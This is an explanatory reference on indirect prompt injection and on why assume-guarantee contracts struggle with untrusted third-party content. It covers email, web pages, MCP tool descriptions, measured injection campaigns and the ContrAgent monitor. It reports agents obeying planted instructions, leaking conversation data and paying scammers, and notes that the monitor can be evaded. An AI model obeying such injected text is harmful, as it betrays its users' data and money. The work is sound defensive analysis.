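# Untrusted third-party content and the limits of assume-guarantee contracts for AI systems

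## Third-party content and the parties who handle it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. The first chatbots built on these models received little beyond what their users typed. Products now also open web pages, search inboxes, read shared files and call other software, and they feed the results to the model. Much of this material comes from people who had no part in building the product and have never dealt with its user. *Third-party content* is text or other data that reaches a model through retrieval, browsing, email, files or tool outputs, and that neither the user nor anyone who configured the system wrote.

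Most third-party content is innocent, and these products are built to handle it. But some authors write text to steer any model that reads it. *Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in third-party content so that a model reading it acts for the content's author.

Untrusted third-party content is a problem for anyone who has to vouch for a whole AI system. Engineers often do this with *assume-guarantee contracts*, in which the maker of each component guarantees certain behaviour on the assumption that everything around the component behaves in a certain way. Emails and web pages from strangers are part of those surroundings, but the people who wrote them have guaranteed nothing. It is unclear whose assumptions cover this text, and which guarantees still hold when it is hostile.

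### How outside text reaches a model

When the term "prompt injection" appeared in 2022, people mostly thought of users typing prompts to override a product's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker, without using the product, plants instructions in material it will later fetch. They made this work against Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications.

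Web pages are the simplest channel. The author publishes the text and waits for a model to read it, perhaps using search engine optimization to make the page easier to find. In one test by Greshake and colleagues, instructions invisible to human visitors still influenced the Bing chat in the browser's sidebar. Email involves less waiting because the sender chooses the inbox. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, a post about Google's own mail and document products, warns that the attack may work without any user input. Documents carry the same risk. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV so that the recruiter's screening model approves it.

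Programmers' AI tools read code and documentation from other people's repositories, and they also look for files of standing instructions in the folder where they are working. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (October 2026), the firm Forever Security found a hostile instruction file, disguised as engineering notes, in a customer's downloads folder. The firm suspects that a website put it there but could not confirm this. Such files normally come from whoever set up the project, but in this case a stranger's text was where the tools look for configuration.

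Tool outputs are the messiest channel. Many tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which servers offer models data and actions. A server returns results, which may include text from anyone, and supplies a description of each tool that the model reads beforehand. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious server can hide instructions in those descriptions and extract data. The vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox found prompt injection or tampered tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious, so the figure does not show how common the problem is among all MCP servers. Ox could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers.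 For the rest, an integrator would not know whom to hold to an agreement.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from content

Suppose a mail assistant can read a user's inbox and send messages, and the user asks it for a summary of the morning's mail. The product's software joins its own standing instructions, the user's request and the text of each new message into one long sequence of *tokens* (short chunks of text), and passes the sequence to the model. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the end and repeats. If the output is formatted as a command to send a message, the software sends the message.

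The model's only input is that one sequence. Developers can put markers around the email text and train the model to disregard instructions inside them. This helps, but the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes some continuations less likely than others. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles a database command into a web form. Programmers fixed that problem with queries that keep the form's contents in a separate slot, where the database engine can never run them as a command. A language model has no such slot, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component with authority that someone without authority can trick into using it. His argument does not settle how rarely such attacks succeed against a well-trained model, which has to be measured.

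*Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, published by the browser company Brave in June 2026, demonstrates the mechanism. Brave's researchers asked Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web for AI agents, to summarise a page they had prepared. The agent opened a form that the researchers controlled, entered the conversation so far and submitted it, reporting each step as though it were part of the task. Brave competes with Mozilla, but Mozilla confirmed the flaw and fixed it. The researchers also tried Cotypist, an autocomplete program whose model runs entirely on the user's computer, and text in a local document changed its suggestions in the same way. The user had to press a key to accept a suggestion, so the potential harm was much smaller.

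### Five parties and their agreements

The mail assistant involves five parties, though one company may fill several of the roles. The table lists the usual agreements, but the details vary by product.

| Party | Role in the mail assistant | Usual agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model and supplies it | With the integrator |
| Integrator | Builds the assistant, writes its standing instructions, connects it to the inbox | With the model developer, the tool provider and the user |
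| Tool provider | Supplies the connector that fetches and sends messages | With the integrator, and often with the user, who has a mailbox there |
| User | Owns the inbox and asks the assistant for things | With the integrator, and often with the tool provider |
| Content author | Writes an email that lands in the inbox | None that covers the assistant |

Google develops the Gemini models, builds them into its Workspace products and runs the underlying mail service, so a single company holds the roles in three rows of the table. The last row is unchanged.

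The integrator and the user are the assistant's *principals*, the parties whose instructions the model is meant to follow. The content author is not a principal, and this is the only objection to obeying instructions in an email. The sender may have an account with the same mail provider as the user, and the provider's terms may forbid abuse, but that agreement covers use of the mailbox, and the integrator who built the assistant is not a party to it.

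This makes a hostile content author a different problem from a hostile user. A user has opened an account and accepted terms of service, and the integrator can log what the user types, limit it, and close the account. A hostile author has accepted no terms, has no account to close, and often does not know which model will read the text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence of this. It reports 7,887 injections in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a web server sends ahead of a page. More than four in five were in a field called X-AI, and most of the others were in one called X-LLM. Headers naming a particular vendor's product were rare, so most of these injections were addressed to any AI system that read them.

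Some cases fall in between. Greshake and colleagues point out that an attacker can trick people into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chat. The person who accepted the terms then delivers instructions that a stranger wrote.

In this section, "contract" means an assume-guarantee contract, a formal specification that states how a component's surroundings are assumed to behave and how the component behaves in return. "Agreement" means a legal contract, which binds the people who entered into it. An agreement depends on consent, whereas a contract's assumption about incoming email only has to be true. A content author can therefore make the assumption false without breaking any promise, and the integrator who relied on it has no recourse under an agreement.

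Both kinds of document can contribute to a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. A safety case for the mail assistant would have to include a claim about messages from strangers and evidence for it.

### Injections found in the wild

Until recently, most known attacks were researchers' demonstrations. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for real ones on the public web. Its team searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages a month, for known phrasings, then had a Gemini model sort the hits and checked the results by hand. Most of the raw hits were articles and teaching material about prompt injection. Most of the genuine injections were mild. Some were pranks, such as hidden text to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful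 context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google did find malicious text, including a few unsophisticated attempts to steal data and several pages with instructions for an assistant to delete the files on its user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed and attributed most of this activity to individual site owners running experiments or pranks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the increase may reflect a small number of pages.

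Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases, added finds from two services that scan internet-connected machines, and reviewed every match. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Common Crawl alone accounted for 9,676 of those pages, or roughly eight for every million addresses. Only 13 injections were meant to steal data, and 157 were meant to make a system run a command, in some cases a destructive one. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to cause disruption, nearly always by getting the model to produce garbage such as strings of random numbers. Another 4,093 were instructions not to reuse personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Some injections were counted under more than one aim. In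 the team's own trials, the smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and less often when the page's structure was kept intact.

Neither team gives a single figure for the share of injections that are harmless, and the two would probably disagree on one. Khodayari and colleagues class garbage instructions as offensive, while Google might well class them as pranks or attempts to deter crawlers. Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections. Many of these operators seem to be defending their own pages against uninvited machines, so "attacker" is an odd word for them, but their text is no safer for an assistant that obeys it.

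Both searches relied on known wording and publicly crawlable pages, so a careful attacker could escape them. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two campaigns that look like ordinary crime. One used a website that posed as the documentation for a Python package and was made to rank higher in searches by programmers with installation trouble. Text outside the visible page, and in the structured data that search engines use, presented buying a $3 licence by card or cryptocurrency as the routine fix for an error. The site also tried the same fraud on human visitors. The other campaign imitated a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker and used hidden text to instruct models to treat the fake address as the official one.

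Zscaler built its own agent, gave it a payment tool that had no spending limit and used no real money, and ran it on 26 models, four of which paid. Two models mistook the imitation site for the real one in some set-ups, but none did when they had the genuine site for comparison. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox test. The scammers' wallet had received payments, but for larger sums than the site demanded, so they may date from earlier frauds. The campaigns were real, but Zscaler did not show that any agent outside its laboratory had paid.

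Evidence on email, the channel that matters for the mail assistant, comes mainly from companies that sell email security. In May 2026 Sublime Security described phishing messages padded with long stretches of innocuous text, in one case a whole romance novel, in type too small for a person to see. The text contained no instructions and was meant to make an AI filter judge the message harmless. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*, Luke Wescott of Sublime said, "We did not see it work". Daniel Rapp of the security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum about messages that carry two versions, one that the mail program shows to the recipient and an unseen plain-text one that contains an injection.

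The closest match to the mail assistant's situation is a campaign that Barracuda, another email security company, reported on 7 October 2026. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a message that looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment for the human reader. Its hidden text targeted the assistant that summarises the inbox, so that a recipient who overlooked the email might see it again in the summary, marked as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email whose hidden text would add a false task to the summary, telling the recipient to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not disclose how many such messages it had seen. Nobody can crawl private inboxes the way Common Crawl covers the web, so there are samples of these attacks in email but no measure of how common they are.

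## What an assume-guarantee contract says when its assumption fails

If the assumption of an assume-guarantee contract is false, nothing the component does can break the contract. This follows from the formal definition, and engineers have good reasons for wanting it. But it is awkward for the mail assistant, because one email from a stranger is enough to make the assumption false.

### The definition

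The theory starts from *runs*, where a run is a complete record of what happened to every variable of a system. For the mail assistant, one morning's session could be a run, and the variables would include the text of each incoming email, the addresses the user has named and the recipient of each outgoing message. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007), Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone developed their version of the theory for the computers inside products such as cars and aircraft. They treat every specification as the set of runs it accepts.

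A contract is a triple (V, A, G). V lists the variables, A is the set of runs in which the component's surroundings behave as assumed, and G is the set of runs in which the component does what its maker guarantees. The 2007 paper leaves V out of the notation and writes a pair. A component M is also a set of runs, containing every run it can produce. Writing ¬A for the runs outside A, M *satisfies* the contract when

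M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

so that each of its runs either meets the guarantee or falls outside the assumption. Put differently, M has no run in which the assumption holds and the guarantee fails. An environment is *valid* for the contract when all its runs lie in A. M has no duty to bring A about, or even to notice when A is false.

### From shared memory to supply chains

The idea began with programs that run at the same time. Floyd-Hoare logic, an early method for proving programs correct, describes a program by what must be true before it starts and what will be true when it ends. This is not enough when two programs share memory, since either can change a value while the other is using it. In 1983 Cliff Jones added a *rely* condition, which lists the changes that other programs may make, and a *guarantee* condition, which lists the changes that this program may make. Under the definition in Amadio's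 *Operational methods in semantics* (2025), a claim about a program in this form is valid only if the program's own changes obey the guarantee in every computation that starts from an acceptable state and in which every outside change obeys the rely condition. The method has therefore always had a loophole, because a single outside change that violates the rely condition puts the computation outside the claim's scope.

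Amadio works through a garbage collector, the routine that finds memory a program can no longer reach. While the collector marks the reachable memory, the main program keeps running and rearranging it. The collector relies on the reachable set never growing, which the main program guarantees. Each program's assumption is the other's guarantee, and the proof for the pair allows no outside changes. In *Rely-guarantee Reasoning about Concurrent Reactive Systems*, Zhao and Sanán (2023) applied the method to real software of this kind, the memory manager of the real-time operating system Zephyr, and found three bugs in the code.

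Engineers later applied the idea to supply chains. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) unify a family of theories by reducing a contract to two sets, the correct implementations and the legal environments. They are writing for manufacturers, such as carmakers, that assemble parts from many suppliers. They argue that late and expensive failures often happen because a specification describes a part's working conditions incompletely. Writing the assumptions down lets a designer look for the other supplier whose guarantee covers each one.

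### One hostile email

Let A be the assumption "no email tries to steer the assistant" and G be the guarantee "mail goes only to addresses the user named". A run can satisfy both, only A, only G, or neither.

| Emails in the run | Where the assistant sends mail | Does the run break the contract? |
|---|---|---|
| None tries to steer the assistant | Only to named addresses | No |
| None tries to steer the assistant | Somewhere else | Yes |
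| At least one tries | Only to named addresses | No |
| At least one tries | Somewhere else | No |

Suppose forty emails arrive in a morning, and the assistant obeys hidden text in one of them that tells it to forward the inbox to an outside address. This run is outside A, so it lies in G ∪ ¬A and the assistant has satisfied its contract. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction, meaning that the condition holds because the case it covers did not arise. An assistant that ignored the hostile email would also have satisfied the contract, but no better than the one that obeyed.

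The excuse covers the entire run, including what happened before the hostile email. If the assistant leaks a document at nine o'clock for an unrelated reason and the hostile email arrives at eleven, the complete run is still outside A, so the leak doesn't violate the contract. The length of a run therefore matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each email independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steer the assistant. A session of 40 emails then has about a 96% chance of staying inside A, so the contract covers most sessions. If the run is instead a year of 10,000 emails, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, and the contract covers almost no runs.

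The definition is still reasonable for its original purpose. The maker of an electric pump can promise a flow rate at the rated voltage, and it would be unfair to call that promise broken when someone else wires the pump to the wrong supply. But the theory hardly limits what a maker may assume. If no run meets a contract's assumption, every component satisfies the contract. Designers screen out such contracts by checking that a contract is *compatible*, meaning that at least one valid environment exists. A contract that assumes "no email tries to steer the assistant" passes this check, because an inbox without hostile mail is possible.

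A component can also carry several contracts, so that something still holds after one assumption fails. Benveniste and colleagues (2007) illustrate this with a control unit that computes an output and a monitoring unit meant to shut the system down if the control unit fails. One contract assumes that the control unit has no fault and guarantees the normal output. The other assumes only that the monitoring unit has no fault and guarantees that a particular dangerous output never occurs. Together, the two contracts assume only that the units do not both fail.

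The mail assistant's integrator could do the same by adding a second model that checks outgoing messages. But the paper's example depends on the two faults being independent, and a content author has no reason to keep them independent. If the second model also reads the hostile email, that one email can target both models.

### Composing the developer's and the integrator's contracts

The mail assistant is not a single component, so the more useful question is what happens when two parties' contracts meet. The composition rule requires each contract to be in *saturated* form, which the 2007 paper calls canonical. To saturate a contract, replace G with G ∪ ¬A. The same components satisfy it as before, but the excuse is now written into the guarantee. For two saturated contracts, the composed contract is

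G = G1 ∩ G2

A = (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)

The combined contract guarantees everything that either party guarantees. If the assumptions were combined the same way, the outside world would have to supply everything either party assumes, including what the other party already provides. The second term of A removes that duplication, because with it A requires nothing of the outside world in runs where a party breaks its own guarantee.

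Take a deliberately simple pair of contracts:

- The developer assumes that no email tries to steer the model (A1), and guarantees that the model proposes messages only to addresses the user named (G1).
- The integrator assumes that the model proposes messages only to addresses the user named (A2), and guarantees that the software sends mail only to those addresses (G2).

After saturation, G1 becomes "some email tries to steer the model, or the model proposes only named addresses". G2 becomes "the model proposes some other address, or the software sends only to named ones". If both parties keep these guarantees and every email in a run is harmless, then by G1 the model proposes only named addresses. This is the integrator's assumption, A2, so it holds without help from anyone outside. By G2, the software then sends mail only to named addresses, as the user wanted.

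A2 therefore drops out, and the composed assumption simplifies to "no email tries to steer the model, or one of the two parties has broken its guarantee". If the developer and the integrator both keep their guarantees, only A1 remains. This is the *residual assumption*, and whether it holds depends on the people who write emails.

In the theory, a pair of contracts depends on nothing outside itself if the two guarantees together imply each party's assumption. Amadio's garbage collector and main program meet this condition. The mail assistant does not, because no promise about the model or the software that sends mail implies anything about what strangers write. Adding the content author as a third component does not help, because an author who has promised nothing has a contract that assumes nothing and guarantees nothing, and composing it with the other two leaves their composed contract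 unchanged.

Adding a party that does make promises still leaves an assumption about strangers. The mail provider might guarantee to deliver no message that tries to steer an assistant, provided that attackers use only techniques its filter recognises. This would discharge A1 but replace it with the assumption about attackers' techniques, which is weaker and so probably better. The developer could get a similar improvement by weakening A1 itself. A contract can even assume nothing about the attacker, but it then usually guarantees less.

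Careless drafting can leave a worse assumption than A1. Suppose the developer guarantees that the model resists injection provided that the integrator restricts the assistant's permissions, while the integrator guarantees to restrict permissions provided that the model resists injection. If neither does its part, both assumptions are false, so neither party has broken its contract. Composing the two contracts with the formula leaves the residual assumption that at least one party does its part. This assumption formally belongs to the environment, which controls neither party. Each contract looks sensible when read alone, and the gap appears only in the composition.

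### Two parts that some environment could make work

Another branch of the theory concerns when two components are compatible. The 2018 monograph credits Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger with proposing and popularising *interface theories*, which describe a component's assumptions and guarantees in a single object. Their interface automata, from 2001, describe a component as a machine with states, each of which accepts only certain inputs. For example, a file service accepts a request to read only after a request to open. The assumption that users will not ask to read first is implicit in the inputs each state does not accept.

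To compose two of these machines, the designer builds a combined one that tracks both, and marks as an error every state in which one part sends something that the other cannot accept at that moment. The designer then deletes every state from which no environment could prevent an error. If the starting state remains, the parts are compatible, and the inputs that the remaining machine accepts show how the environment has to behave. De Alfaro and Henzinger called this approach optimistic, because two parts are compatible if *some* environment can make them work together. The 2007 paper similarly defines components as incompatible only if every environment violates at least one assumption.

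Ordinary software needs this leniency. If parts had to work in every conceivable environment, the file service would be compatible with no other part, because some conceivable user would try to read a file before opening it. The leniency also suits cases where someone will design the environment later, knowing the result of the composition.

In the mail assistant, one part reads email and proposes messages, and the other sends them but accepts only addresses the user has named. An error occurs when the reading part proposes any other address. The two parts are still compatible, because a helpful environment can always prevent the error by delivering only harmless email. The composition is effectively a game in which the environment plays on the designers' side. A hostile content author plays against them, and can use the list of inputs to avoid to choose what to try.

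The interface automata analysis of the mail assistant is correct. It shows that the parts can work together under a condition, which is again the residual assumption. But "compatible" does not mean "safe". Safety against a hostile author requires that *no* environment can reach the error, a much stronger claim that the optimistic check does not test.

### ContrAgent and its two verdicts

Everything so far concerns design, before the system runs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies the same (V, A, G) definition while an AI agent is working. The agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, and the paper's system, ContrAgent, monitors those calls. ContrAgent grew out of open-source software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

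In ContrAgent, the component is the agent and a run is its sequence of tool calls. The variables are yes-or-no tests that software can evaluate without calling a model, such as whether the agent has called a given tool, whether an argument matches a pattern or whether a total exceeds a limit. The agent's actions determine the results of some tests, and its environment determines the rest through tool results, user input, granted permissions and the actions of other agents. An assumption may use only environment tests, while a guarantee may use both kinds.

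ContrAgent translates each assumption and each guarantee into a small machine that follows the run step by step. At every step a contract has one of three values:

- *Idle*: the assumption has failed for good.
- *Fail*: the guarantee has failed for good, and the assumption has not.
- *Active*: neither has happened yet.

ContrAgent reports an invalid environment if any contract is idle, and a violation by the agent if any contract fails. The plain formula G ∪ ¬A cannot distinguish an invalid environment from normal operation, because it counts a run with a failed assumption as kept. During live use, ContrAgent blocks on either verdict. If an agent may refund at most $42 and proposes $50, ContrAgent stops the call before the money moves. If a tool result violates an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold it from the model, but this does not undo whatever the tool did to produce the result.

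This largely closes the loophole for a mail assistant under live supervision. ContrAgent would block the nine o'clock leak as a broken guarantee, because the hostile email had not yet arrived. When ContrAgent grades a recording of the same run, however, it considers the whole run, finds that the assumption failed at eleven and reports no violation by the agent. The loophole therefore remains open when recordings are used to decide who was at fault. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for guarantees that a single bad step can break, the live and recorded verdicts agree on runs in which the assumption holds. They also caution that if an assumption depends on later events, attribution stays provisional until the run ends.

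They tested ContrAgent on four existing benchmarks, two about blocking calls and two about grading recordings.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Comparison | With ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPBench | Following customer-service procedures, live | Unguarded agent: 91% success on permitted tasks, 32% of forbidden tasks handled safely | 90% and 98% |
| AgentDojo | Resisting instructions planted in tool outputs, on recorded runs of 22 models | 18.0% attack success rate | 5.3% |
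| R-Judge | Telling safe from unsafe records, 571 in all | GPT-4o as judge: F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 74.4% | 91.8% |
| τ²-bench | Grading customer-service conversations | Claude 3.7 reaches the right outcome on all four attempts in 25–60% of tasks, depending on the domain | 0% when all four attempts must also follow the written rules |

ContrAgent's clearest success is on SOPBench. Putting the procedure into the agent's prompt achieved 94% safety, but success on permitted tasks fell to 64%, and using a second language model as a guard cut task success to 24%. With a weaker model, safety dropped to 45% with prompting alone but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Task success with ContrAgent fell to 68%, because blocking wrong actions doesn't make a weak model able to finish the task.

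The τ²-bench zero is less damning than it looks, because nearly all of Claude 3.7's passing runs broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the figures are 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

The AgentDojo result matters most for third-party content, but it needs more careful interpretation. ContrAgent treated any value from a tool output that the user had not mentioned as untrusted, and blocked calls that would act on such a value unless it was one of the task's legitimate targets. Those targets came from the benchmark's own reference solutions and default data. A real inbox has no such list, so ContrAgent would probably do worse there than the 5.3% it achieved on the benchmark. A variant that learned its contracts from recordings of the attacks reached 1.7%, but the researchers scored it on the same attacks and describe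 the result as a diagnostic.

For GPT-4o under AgentDojo's main attack, the version of ContrAgent without learned contracts cut attack success from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of its ordinary tasks, against 72.6% with no defence. One of AgentDojo's own defences, which uses a language model to prune the agent's tools, cut attack success further, to 6.84%, with the same 71.8% of tasks completed. But it takes about half a second per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent.

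Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent and others changed its answer to the user, so a monitor that watches calls had nothing to stop. In the rest, the attacker got the agent to make a harmful call using legitimate values. All of these attacks were recorded before ContrAgent existed, so none was designed to evade it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could probably evade it because the monitor matches values literally and loses track of information that the model has rewritten.

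The contract's assumption does little to protect against injection. Xiao and colleagues' rule for this case requires the agent to get a fresh confirmation after reading untrusted content and before sending anything. Their formula for the rule mentions only the agent's own calls, so under their definitions the rule has to be part of the guarantee. The agent therefore needs the confirmation whatever the email contains. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often a verdict of "the assumption failed" is correct, so the evidence for ContrAgent is about guarantees.

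### Locating a fault and making someone answer for it

Benveniste and colleagues claimed in 2018 that contracts help "assign responsibilities to a precise stake holder", and suggested that contracts could be the technical counterpart of the legal agreements between firms. This is plausible in a supply chain. Suppose a brake controller assumes a fresh sensor reading every ten milliseconds, and a log shows that one came late. The sensor's supplier guaranteed that timing and signed an agreement with the carmaker. The log entry locates the fault, but the supplier is responsible because it had already agreed to answer for that reading.

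No one is responsible for meeting the assumption "No email tries to steer the assistant", because the people who write the content have agreed to nothing. A log entry saying that the assumption failed might help an investigator, but it may not identify the sender, since "environment" covers everything except the component. In ContrAgent, the environment includes the user's input and the permissions that the integrator granted, so a bare verdict of an invalid environment could mean a hostile stranger or a mistake by the integrator. Xiao and colleagues make a more modest claim here than the monograph does. ContrAgent's report names the contract, the action and the side that failed, and an operator then reads the recording to find out whether the agent, the environment or the rule itself was at fault.

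The verdict also depends on how someone chose to write the contract. Take the forwarded inbox again and grade the recording under three versions of A, with the same guarantee each time:

- If A is "no email contains a known attack phrase" and the hostile email contains one, the environment failed.
- If the author avoided the known phrases, A holds and the agent failed.
- If A is simply "true", the agent failed in either case.

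The leak is the same in all three cases. ContrAgent also can't use the natural assumption, "no email tries to steer the assistant", because no simple test can decide whether it holds. Any substitute test will misclassify some hostile emails.

Whoever writes A therefore allocates responsibility at that point, and the monitor only applies the allocation. Defenders of contracts can reasonably reply that this is the main benefit of contracts, because the other parties can see a written assumption and object to it before anything goes wrong, whereas a hidden one surfaces after the leak. That benefit depends on the parties being able to read and refuse each other's contracts. It is weaker for the user, who bears the loss when the inbox leaks and is unlikely to see the contract between the developer and the integrator. The mathematics also allows a party to assume away its hardest problem, provided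 that at least one valid environment exists.

Blocking an input that violates the assumption changes who is responsible more than recording the violation does. If the integrator's monitor withholds every email that fails a test, the integrator in effect guarantees that no such email reaches the model. If one does get through, the fault lies in the monitor, whose maker is known. The outside world remains responsible only for hostile emails that pass the test, and the integrator chose that test.

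## What a contract may assume about an attacker

Since writing a contract's assumption also allocates responsibility, the hard part for the mail assistant is what to write about people who send hostile email. There are three options:

- A *conduct assumption* is about what people outside the system choose to do, for example "authors do not attack".
- An *access assumption* is about what they are able to do, for example "authors can add text to the inbox and nothing else".
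- The contract can also make no assumption, so that A is true in every run.

The table shows what each choice means when the inbox leaks and the guarantee is still that mail goes only to addresses the user named.

| Why the inbox leaked | "Authors do not attack" | "Authors can only add text to the inbox" | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant obeyed a hostile email | Contract kept | Contract broken | Contract broken |
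| A hostile author got an address onto the user's contact list | Contract kept | Contract kept | Contract broken |
| A hostile author took over the integrator's server | Contract kept | Contract kept | Contract broken |
| The software had a bug, and nobody attacked | Contract broken | Contract broken | Contract broken |

One hostile email breaks the conduct assumption, so the leak again does not violate the contract, but the access assumption allows an attacker to add text to the inbox, so under it the leak is a violation.

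An access assumption can be false too. Suppose the mail program saves every new correspondent as a contact, and the integrator's software treats contacts as addresses the user has named. A stranger can then add an address to the contact list by sending one email. But the integrator chose to connect that list and could have found the problem by testing it.

If a contract assumes nothing about the attacker, its guarantee must hold against every attack, including one by an intruder who rewrites the assistant's software. No software maker can promise that. A contract that claims to assume nothing about an attacker therefore usually assumes nothing about how the attacker behaves, but relies on an unstated limit on what the attacker can access.

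### Who can make an assumption true

In the rest of this reference, an assumption assigns responsibility only if an identified party can make it true, or can check it and act when it fails.

1. To hold people responsible for an assumption is to expect them to answer for its failure. This is reasonable only if they could have prevented the failure or limited its effects.
2. Whether strangers send hostile email depends on the strangers, who have agreed to nothing and whom nobody can identify in advance.
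3. No other party can make that choice for them, or reliably tell a hostile email from an innocent one in time to act.
4. A conduct assumption about strangers therefore places responsibility on nobody.
5. What strangers can write to depends on how the mail provider and the integrator have set up their systems. Both are identifiable, and both can check.
6. An access assumption can therefore place responsibility on them.

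The test gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. A mail provider may be able to keep strangers out of the contact list without having committed to do so, in which case someone still has to get that commitment.

The premise most open to dispute is that nobody can reliably recognise a hostile email. Filters catch some of them, and an integrator who runs one can take responsibility for how well it works, but nobody is responsible for the emails it misses. If filters became nearly perfect, this premise would fail and the conduct assumption would pass the test.

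One could also dispute the link between responsibility and control. An insurer pays for fires that it could not have prevented, and an integrator could likewise agree to cover losses from hostile email. The integrator would then be responsible because of that agreement, whatever the assume-guarantee contract assumed.

A contract may still make some assumptions about how identified people will behave. For example, it may assume that the integrator's staff put nothing hostile in the standing instructions, because the integrator hires those people and can review their work.

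### Reasoning from what an attacker can reach

*Compositional System Security with Interface-Confined Adversaries* (Garg, Franklin and colleagues, 2010) gives a general method for proving security properties from assumptions about an adversary's access. It models a system as a set of programs running at the same time. The analyst knows some of these programs. The others belong to an adversary and could contain anything, but they can affect the system only by calling a fixed set of functions, the *interface*. An *interface-confined adversary*, whatever its goals, may call these functions in any order, any number of times, and combine them into new functions.

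To show that a property holds whatever program the adversary runs, the analyst has to establish five things:

- Each interface function preserves the property when it runs to completion.
- Each interface function also preserves it at every moment before it returns.
- The adversary's own computation between calls preserves it.
- The property is *compositional*: if it holds from time t₀ to t₁ and from t₁ to t₂, it holds from t₀ to t₂.
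- The adversary has no way to act except through the interface.

Any run of the adversary's program is a series of interface calls with private computation in between. The property holds over each piece, so it holds over the whole run. The last item on the list is the access assumption, which the analyst has to justify from knowledge of the particular system.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the method with a class that hands in homework through a shared file system. Student n has file n. At the start, the teacher has *administrate* permission on every file, which is the power to grant permissions, and nobody has any other permission. The teacher's program waits for messages containing a student number n and a permission. If the permission is read or write, the program grants it to student n on file n. The students may run any programs they like, and the aim is to prove that only student n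 can ever change file n:

1. The teacher's program never grants administrate permission.
2. The file system lets a user add permissions on a file only if that user has administrate permission on it.
3. Only the teacher, therefore, ever has administrate permission.
4. The teacher's program grants write permission on file n only to student n.
5. The file system lets a user change a file only if that user has write permission on it.

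The claims about the teacher come from analysing the teacher's program, and those about the file system, which apply to every student, come from analysing its functions. The conclusion that only the teacher has administrate permission needs an argument over time, because it holds at each moment only if it held at every earlier one. Garg and colleagues took this kind of argument from the rely-guarantee method and extended it to programs the analyst has never seen.

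The proof also depends on an assumption about conduct, that the teacher runs only the program the researchers analysed. But the teacher is an identified person who can ensure this. For everyone else, the proof needs only their access to be limited.

Datta, Franklin and colleagues point out in *On Adversary Models and Compositional Security* that if a proof relies only on a property that every interface function preserves, any attack that leaves that property intact will fail, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A filter that looks for known attack phrases gives no such guarantee.

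Datta and colleagues also describe an access assumption that stopped being true. Some computers contain a tamper-proof chip that records a fingerprint of each program as it loads, so that a remote party can check what software is running. This works only if no unrecorded program can add fingerprints to the chip. The original standard ensured this, but a later extension added an instruction, latelaunch, that starts an unrecorded program with full access to the chip. That program can add fingerprints of software the machine never loaded. Datta and colleagues report that an analysis treating each instruction as an interface function exposed the problem, because the proof failed only for latelaunch.

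The mail assistant faces the same risk whenever the integrator connects another tool. If the assistant starts reading the user's calendar and strangers can send invitations to it, the assumption "authors can add text to the inbox and nothing else" becomes false. The integrator made the change and can be asked about it.

### Safety beside any opponent

An older idea, robust safety, assumes less about the attacker. In *Authenticity by Typing for Security Protocols* (2002), Gordon and Jeffrey call a program *safe* if none of its own runs breaks its specification, and *robustly safe* if it remains safe when it runs beside any opponent. They credit the word "robust" to Grumberg and Long.

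In one of their examples, two parties, A and B, share a secret key, and A sends B encrypted messages. The specification requires that B accept each message no more often than A sent it. The protocol meets this requirement when no one interferes, because A and B never duplicate a message. But an opponent who cannot read a message can still copy it from the network and deliver it twice, and B will accept it twice, so the protocol is safe but not robustly safe. In the repaired version, B first sends a fresh random number, A includes it in the encrypted reply, and B accepts only one reply to each number.

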